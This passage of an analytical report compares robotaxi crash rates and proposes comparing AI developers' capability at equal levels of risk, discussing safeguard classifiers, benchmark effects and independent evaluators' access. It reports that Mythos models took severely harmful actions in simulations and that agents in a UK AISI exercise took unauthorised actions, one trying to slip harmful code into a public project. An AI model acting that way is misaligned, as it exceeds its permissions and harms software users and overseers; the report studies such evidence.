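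That doesn't make the record good. If a car with a monitor only matches ordinary drivers, the car alone is probably worse than they are.

In newer data on cars without monitors, Motorhead counted 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles up to September 2026. The rate fell from roughly 20 crashes per million miles before August to roughly 10 afterwards. The fall may be chance, but it gives no sign of the deterioration that Motorhead describes. Motorhead reported a surge from three crashes a month in early summer to nine in August, but the fleet was also driving much more.

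Only one of the 24 crashes caused an injury, by Motorhead's count. One injury crash in 2 million miles is a rate of 0.5 per million, with an interval from almost zero to 2.8. The whole interval is below Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, 3.25, but it includes the IIHS benchmark of 1.42. Waymo's rate in Austin is 0.52, so the two companies look equal on injuries, although Tesla's true rate could be five times higher.

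Test drives can distort these small numbers. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight crashes involving Tesla's Cybercab in the two months after its launch. The two with injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver on board, and the four in driverless service were all at about 5 mph or less.

### Taxi drivers as the benchmark

DSHR's Blog argues that robotaxis should be compared with the taxi drivers they replace. It cites a 2006 report on a New York study in which taxi and livery drivers' crash rates were one-third lower than other drivers'. If that held in Waymo's cities, the IIHS benchmark would fall from 4.06 to 2.7 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68 to 53 percent. Fortune's estimates for Tesla would rise to between six and twelve times the human rate.

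Better evidence is scarce. In July 2026 the Hunter College report estimated that New York's for-hire drivers were about 14 times safer than the city's average driver, and also safer than Waymo. Days later its publishers withdrew the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Waymo knows of no public crash and mileage data for taxi drivers that would support a broad comparison.

A city deciding whether to license robotaxis should care about this benchmark. It matters much less for ranking Waymo against Tesla, because changing a shared human benchmark scales both companies' results by the same factor.

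### Avoiding hard roads

An operator can lower its crash rate by avoiding difficult roads. Suppose operators A and B each drive 10 million miles, and B is the better driver on every kind of road.

| | Quiet roads | Busy roads | Overall rate | Rate on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 million miles, 1.0 crash per million | 1 million miles, 5.0 per million | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| B | 5 million miles, 0.8 per million | 5 million miles, 4.0 per million | 2.4 | 2.4 |

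A has the lower overall rate only because it drives mostly on quiet roads. Its caution really does spare people from crashes, but it isn't evidence of better driving. To compare skill, an analyst can apply the same mix of roads to both operators:

adjusted rate = Σ (share of road type in the common mix × crash rate on that road type)

With equal shares of quiet and busy roads, A's crash rate is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 5.0 = 3.0, which is higher than B's. Publishing a separate rate for each road type would also show this and let readers choose their own mix of roads.

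Reweighting can't help if A has never driven on busy roads, because A has no busy-road crash rate to put into the formula. The analyst can then compare the two only on quiet roads. Broad road categories can also hide differences in caution. Two fleets may both drive on busy streets, but one may avoid difficult left turns or stop service in heavy rain. Matching by small areas and by hour would catch more of these differences.

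### What a Waymo–Tesla comparison lacks

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage for small squares of the map. If Tesla did the same in Austin, where both companies operate, an analyst could compare their crash rates on largely the same streets. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, though, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies release little or nothing.

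Tesla would need to publish its monthly miles by area and road type, with separate totals for cars with a monitor, without one and under remote control. Both companies would need to add the time of day and whether anyone was on board. An independent reviewer would then have to judge the severity of every crash by the same rule, as the IIHS researchers did for the years up to 2024. They warn that reading each report by hand will become impractical as the fleets grow, and want NHTSA to record damage and injuries in standard categories.

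A reliable comparison also requires more miles from Tesla. Waymo had driven 21 million driverless miles in Austin by June, about ten times Tesla's driverless total in September. Suppose each company had driven 20 million comparable miles there and Tesla's true rate of injury crashes was twice Waymo's. We would expect about 10 injury crashes for Waymo and 21 for Tesla, but chance alone would produce a gap that large between two equally safe fleets more than 5% of the time.

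## Comparing developers at equal risk

Crash rates are easier to compare when two self-driving fleets use the same roads, but one company may still have accepted more crashes in return for faster trips or an earlier launch. Developers of chatbots and agents make the same kind of tradeoff. To tell which developer is ahead in capability, we need to know what each could deliver at the same level of harm.

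### The performance-risk curve

Let u(r) be the most useful performance a developer can deliver when it accepts a risk of r. For a chatbot, u could be the number of tasks it solves out of 100, and r the number of dangerous requests it answers out of every 1,000 it receives. Developer A leads developer B at risk r if

u_A(r) > u_B(r)

The curve never slopes down, because a developer allowed to take more risk can always keep its old settings. The curve's height depends on the safeguards as well as the model, since a more accurate classifier blocks fewer harmless requests at the same risk.

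A released product shows the public one point on its developer's curve of capability against risk. Two developers' points are sometimes enough to show which one leads. If A solves 70 tasks at risk 1 and B solves 60 at risk 2, A leads at both levels. With a risk limit of 2, A could solve at least 70 tasks without changing anything, and with a limit of 1, B could solve at most 60. B might still lead at a higher limit, such as 5.

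If one developer's product performs better but is also riskier, comparing the two products doesn't show which developer is more capable. For example, Fable 5 scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If Fable 5 was also the safer product, the result shows a lead for Anthropic, unless the gap is due to sampling error. If GPT-5.5 was safer, OpenAI might have scored higher with safeguards as loose as Anthropic's.

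### A worked example

Suppose developer A's product solves 70 tasks and answers two dangerous requests per 1,000, while developer B's solves 60 tasks and answers one. Testers then loosen B's safeguards until it also answers two per 1,000, and it now solves 75 tasks. B leads by five tasks at equal risk, although A leads by ten when the products are compared as released.

The verdict depends on the size of B's gain.

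| B's gain between risk 1 and risk 2 | B at risk 2 | A at risk 2 | Leader at risk 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | A by 10 |
| 5 | 65 | 70 | A by 5 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| 15 | 75 | 70 | B by 5 |
| 20 | 80 | 70 | B by 10 |

If the testers estimate the gain at 15 points, give or take 7, B's lead is between −2 and 12 points. B is probably ahead, but A could be.

More generally, B leads at A's level of risk if B's average gain per unit of extra risk is more than

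(u_A − u_B) / (r_A − r_B)

using the scores and risks of the released products. In this example the break-even slope is 10 points per unit. If A had been at risk 3, an average of 5 points per unit would have been enough.

### Estimating the slope

Two versions of a model with the same weights but different safeguards give two data points for one developer. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differed by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. To calculate a slope, testers would also have to send both versions the same dangerous requests and count how many each one answers. Records of real misuse would be a poor substitute, because Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted organisations, which are less likely than the public to make such requests.

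A developer could trace more of its curve by varying a classifier's threshold. Many classifiers give each request a score for how dangerous it looks and block everything above a cut-off. Testers can run the same useful tasks and the same dangerous requests at several cut-offs. For developer B, the results might look like this:

| Classifier setting | Dangerous requests answered per 1,000 | Tasks solved out of 100 |
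|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 60 |
| Medium | 2 | 75 |
| Loose | 4 | 79 |
| Off | 50 | 80 |

B gains 15 tasks from the first extra unit of risk but only four from the next two combined. An analyst who assumed that every unit adds 15 tasks would predict that B solves 105 out of 100 tasks at risk 4. Testers should therefore measure B as close as possible to the risk that A takes.

A change to the safeguards of a product already on sale gives a rougher estimate. When Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter cyber classifier, its score on APEX-SWE fell by more than ten points, although the model's weights were the same. We would also need to know how many more attacks the new classifier stopped.

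A new version of a model is much less useful for this purpose, because the model and its safeguards change together. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of Anthropic's simulation runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for an earlier Mythos model. Mythos 5.1 also beat Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It is much more likely that Anthropic's whole curve moved up than that taking less risk improves performance, as a slope calculated from these figures would imply.

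Some safeguards cost money without lowering a model's benchmark score. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. If every task carries that overhead, a fixed budget covers a sixth fewer tasks. A benchmark that gives each model the same number of attempts, regardless of cost, would not show this loss.

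### Frontier methods in economics

Economists have long compared firms in a similar way. In *The Measurement of Productive Efficiency*, Farrell (1957) drew a frontier through the producers that got the most output from their inputs, and scored the others by their distance from it. He distinguished technical efficiency (getting the most out of given inputs) from price efficiency (choosing the right mix of inputs at current prices). The height of a developer's curve is like technical efficiency, and where the developer chooses to operate on the curve is more like price efficiency.

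*Productivity and Undesirable Outputs* (Chung, Färe and Grosskopf, 1997) added pollution to this kind of analysis and applied it to Swedish pulp and paper mills. The method credits a mill for making more paper and for polluting less. It can also be used to compare developers, with the harm they cause in place of pollution.

These methods work best with many similar producers. If the only developers are A, which completes 70 tasks at risk 2, and B, which completes 60 at risk 1, neither beats the other on both measures, so both are on the frontier and get the top score. Researchers can use data from many paper mills to estimate what a typical mill would produce if it polluted more. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and their models and classifiers differ, so an estimate of how many more tasks B would complete if it accepted more risk has to come from tests of B.

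### Limits of the comparison

A single number for risk combines harms that people may weigh differently. One chatbot might be strict about biology and lax about hacking, while its rival is the reverse. A developer clearly leads if it delivers more and is no worse on any kind of harm. Otherwise, which developer leads depends on how the harms are weighted. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, whether Google's or OpenAI's agents looked safer depended on whether reading a protected record counted as a violation. An evaluator can publish the comparison under several sets of weights and show whether the leader changes.

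Serious harm is also rare, which makes r hard to measure. A system that answers none of 1,000 dangerous requests could still have a true rate of three per 1,000, by the same rule as for crash-free miles. An evaluator would have to send about 23,000 dangerous requests to each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between rates of one and two per 1,000.

Evaluators can get more data by making harm more likely, but the results then apply to a different situation. eWeek reports that in one UK AISI exercise, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it said the set-up didn't reflect commercial use. The exercise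 is good evidence that the model can misbehave, but it doesn't measure the risk of the product customers buy.

The curves may also cross, as the risk-coverage curves of models that abstain can. Suppose A would lose only 5 points if it tightened its safeguards to risk 1. A would then lead B by 65 to 60 at risk 1, while B leads by 75 to 70 at risk 2, so neither developer is better overall. A hospital that can tolerate very little harm should choose A, and a buyer who accepts risk 2 should choose B.

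### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster rarely has enough data to draw either curve, but can still avoid the most common mistakes:

1. **Fix the version.** Decide whether the question concerns a public product, a restricted model or a company's best internal model, and which test settles it.
2. **Record the safeguards and date of every score.** Include any fallback model, and don't treat a missing result as a bad one. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days.
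3. **Adjust for release lag** if the question is about who has the technology. If it is about who sells the best product, use release dates.
4. **Report a range.** It should cover blocked questions, sampling error and uncertainty about the slope.
5. **Name the evidence that would change the verdict**, such as a paired test or a rival's launch.

Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* gives the rules for a question on the betting site Polymarket. The winner will be the company with the highest-ranked model on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026, with style control off. Arena scores break ties in rank, and the alphabetical order of the companies' names breaks any ties that remain.

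Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes a similar question for December 2025 that used Arena scores with style control on. The two sets of rules could produce different winners from the same votes. When LMSYS introduced style control in 2024, one model dropped 12 places.

The question is about public models with their safeguards on, so a forecaster shouldn't correct for refusals. If refusals lower a model's Arena score by 13 points, it is 13 points further from winning. Turning style control off may slightly increase this loss for cautious developers, because the adjustment for length probably restores some of those points.

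Release lag needs no correction here either, because a model still unreleased on 31 December can't win. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, so a late Anthropic entry is less likely, however strong its internal models are. A new model from OpenAI or Google would have to be public and ranked by noon on 31 December.

The forecaster can start from the current gap to estimate a probability. Suppose the leading company is 12 points ahead in early December, and sampling error and later changes in the votes together have a standard error of 8 points. If nobody launches anything, the company has a 93 percent chance of staying ahead. If there is also a 20 percent chance that a rival launches a model that takes first place, the leader's overall chance falls to about 75 percent. It would fall further if a rival announced a launch date, and might also fall if Arena changed its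 method or the leading model got a stricter classifier.

If the question were instead which company has the most capable model, released or not, the forecaster would start from tests run without safeguards, add what is known about internal models, and give a much wider range.

### Is restriction itself evidence of capability?

Developers often restrict a model because it is capable, so a forecaster might take the restriction as a sign of strength. OpenAI's rules tie restrictions to capability. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* stated that even without safeguards, OpenAI's most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. By September 2026, Astra had become the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access,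 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

A developer's decision to restrict a model is some evidence of the model's capability. Suppose half of a group of new models have crossed a danger level, and developers restrict 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. A restricted model then has an 80 percent chance of having crossed that level.

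Tighter restrictions on a developer's model don't show that it is more capable than a rival's. The rival may have an equally dangerous model but tolerate more risk, or have a better classifier that lets it release the model more widely. Restrictions can also be poorly targeted. Kimi K2.6 refused 95 percent of the protein-design requests in *RefusalBench*, but that doesn't show that it is the most capable model in biology.

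Once testers have run a model without its safeguards, the safeguards add little evidence about its capability. Astra has its safeguards because of its cyber test results, so a forecaster who raised its score for both would count the same ability twice.

### Do corrections excuse bad products?

A company with a frustrating chatbot could blame its poor scores on safety. If analysts then add back every point lost to refusals, the company has less reason to fix the product.

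An equal-risk comparison gives a developer credit only for the lost performance it could recover at its rival's level of risk. A developer whose classifier blocks nurses' questions and lets dangerous ones through gets less performance at a given level of risk, so it loses the comparison. Anthropic should likewise get little credit for Opus 4.7's extra refusals in *RefusalBench*, because most of them blocked harmless requests.

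The objection is stronger against scores with all safeguards off, which ignore the quality of the safeguards completely.

### Invented claims and outside evaluators

A company can also claim that it is holding back a far better model, and outsiders usually can't test the claim. A forecaster shouldn't add points for it without evidence. A result that others can check, such as a mathematical proof, supports the claim, but only for its own subject. Checking the claim more broadly requires someone independent with access inside the company.

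Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company argued that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of that information would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories but can't veto METR's reports, and METR may say whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

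A METR team worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them. Those dates let METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline, which largely removes the distortion from release lag. But METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and was not given the chance.

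METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In METR's main analysis, benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible explanations for the difference, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If they are less tuned, public benchmarks understate Anthropic's position.

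These figures describe Anthropic's rate of improvement, so they don't show whether it is ahead of OpenAI. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Assessments can be published with less redaction. METR had access to the models themselves in its spring study of internal models at four companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

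The November work also shows that an evaluator can correct a company's public account, which in this case had, if anything, understated what the company's models were doing. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

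OpenAI's programme is less suited to checking claims about hidden models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in November. They are assessing alignment and safeguards, not OpenAI's lead over its rivals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI. The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. If OpenAI claimed that such a model was far ahead, Transluce couldn't use its own tests to publicly confirm or refute the claim.

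Apollo Research has a different restriction. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them.

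Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even employee-like access isn't enough. METR has social ties to AI companies' staff and works in a building that some of them share. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. These are serious objections to relying on METR to police a company. Checking a benchmark score takes fewer people and less authority, but it still requires independence and continued access. Anthropic has already paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek.

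The most useful arrangement for a ranking would be to have one evaluator run the same tasks and the same dangerous requests inside each company. The evaluator could then publish performance and risk, with the date and settings, without describing how anyone built the models.

OpenAI has also begun to publish its models' perplexity over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

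perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better. A classifier that blocks requests doesn't affect this number, which makes it attractive for comparing models with different safeguards. But companies would have to use the same text and count its pieces in the same way, and a model that predicts text well may still be a poor agent.

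### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Mistakes in these comparisons can affect safety directly, because some developers' policies depend on what their rivals do. In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May, but according to Constantin, the company was rewriting it by August.

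Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes recommendations for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally" commit to following them. Instead, it has "competitor-contingent commitments", which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that under the new version of the policy, Anthropic would no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

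Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of personal views, that earlier versions of the policy also let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't hold to similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors honesty about such limits over promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

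To apply either policy correctly, a company has to compare both capability and safeguards. Suppose Anthropic's product and a rival's both score 70, but without safeguards Anthropic's model would score 85 and the rival's 71. A similar model is already on the market if the company compares the products, but not if it compares what someone could do after getting around the safeguards.

Refusal rates can also cause the opposite error, making a real lead look like weaker safeguards. Suppose A and B both operate at risk 1, and A scores 70 to B's 60 because A has a more accurate classifier. B notices that A's chatbot seldom refuses, concludes that A has dropped its safeguards, and loosens its own until it reaches risk 2 and 75 points. A now has a rival whose safeguards really are weaker, and a policy like OpenAI's would let A consider loosening its own. If B had measured how many dangerous requests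 A's chatbot answered, it would have found no reason to loosen its safeguards.
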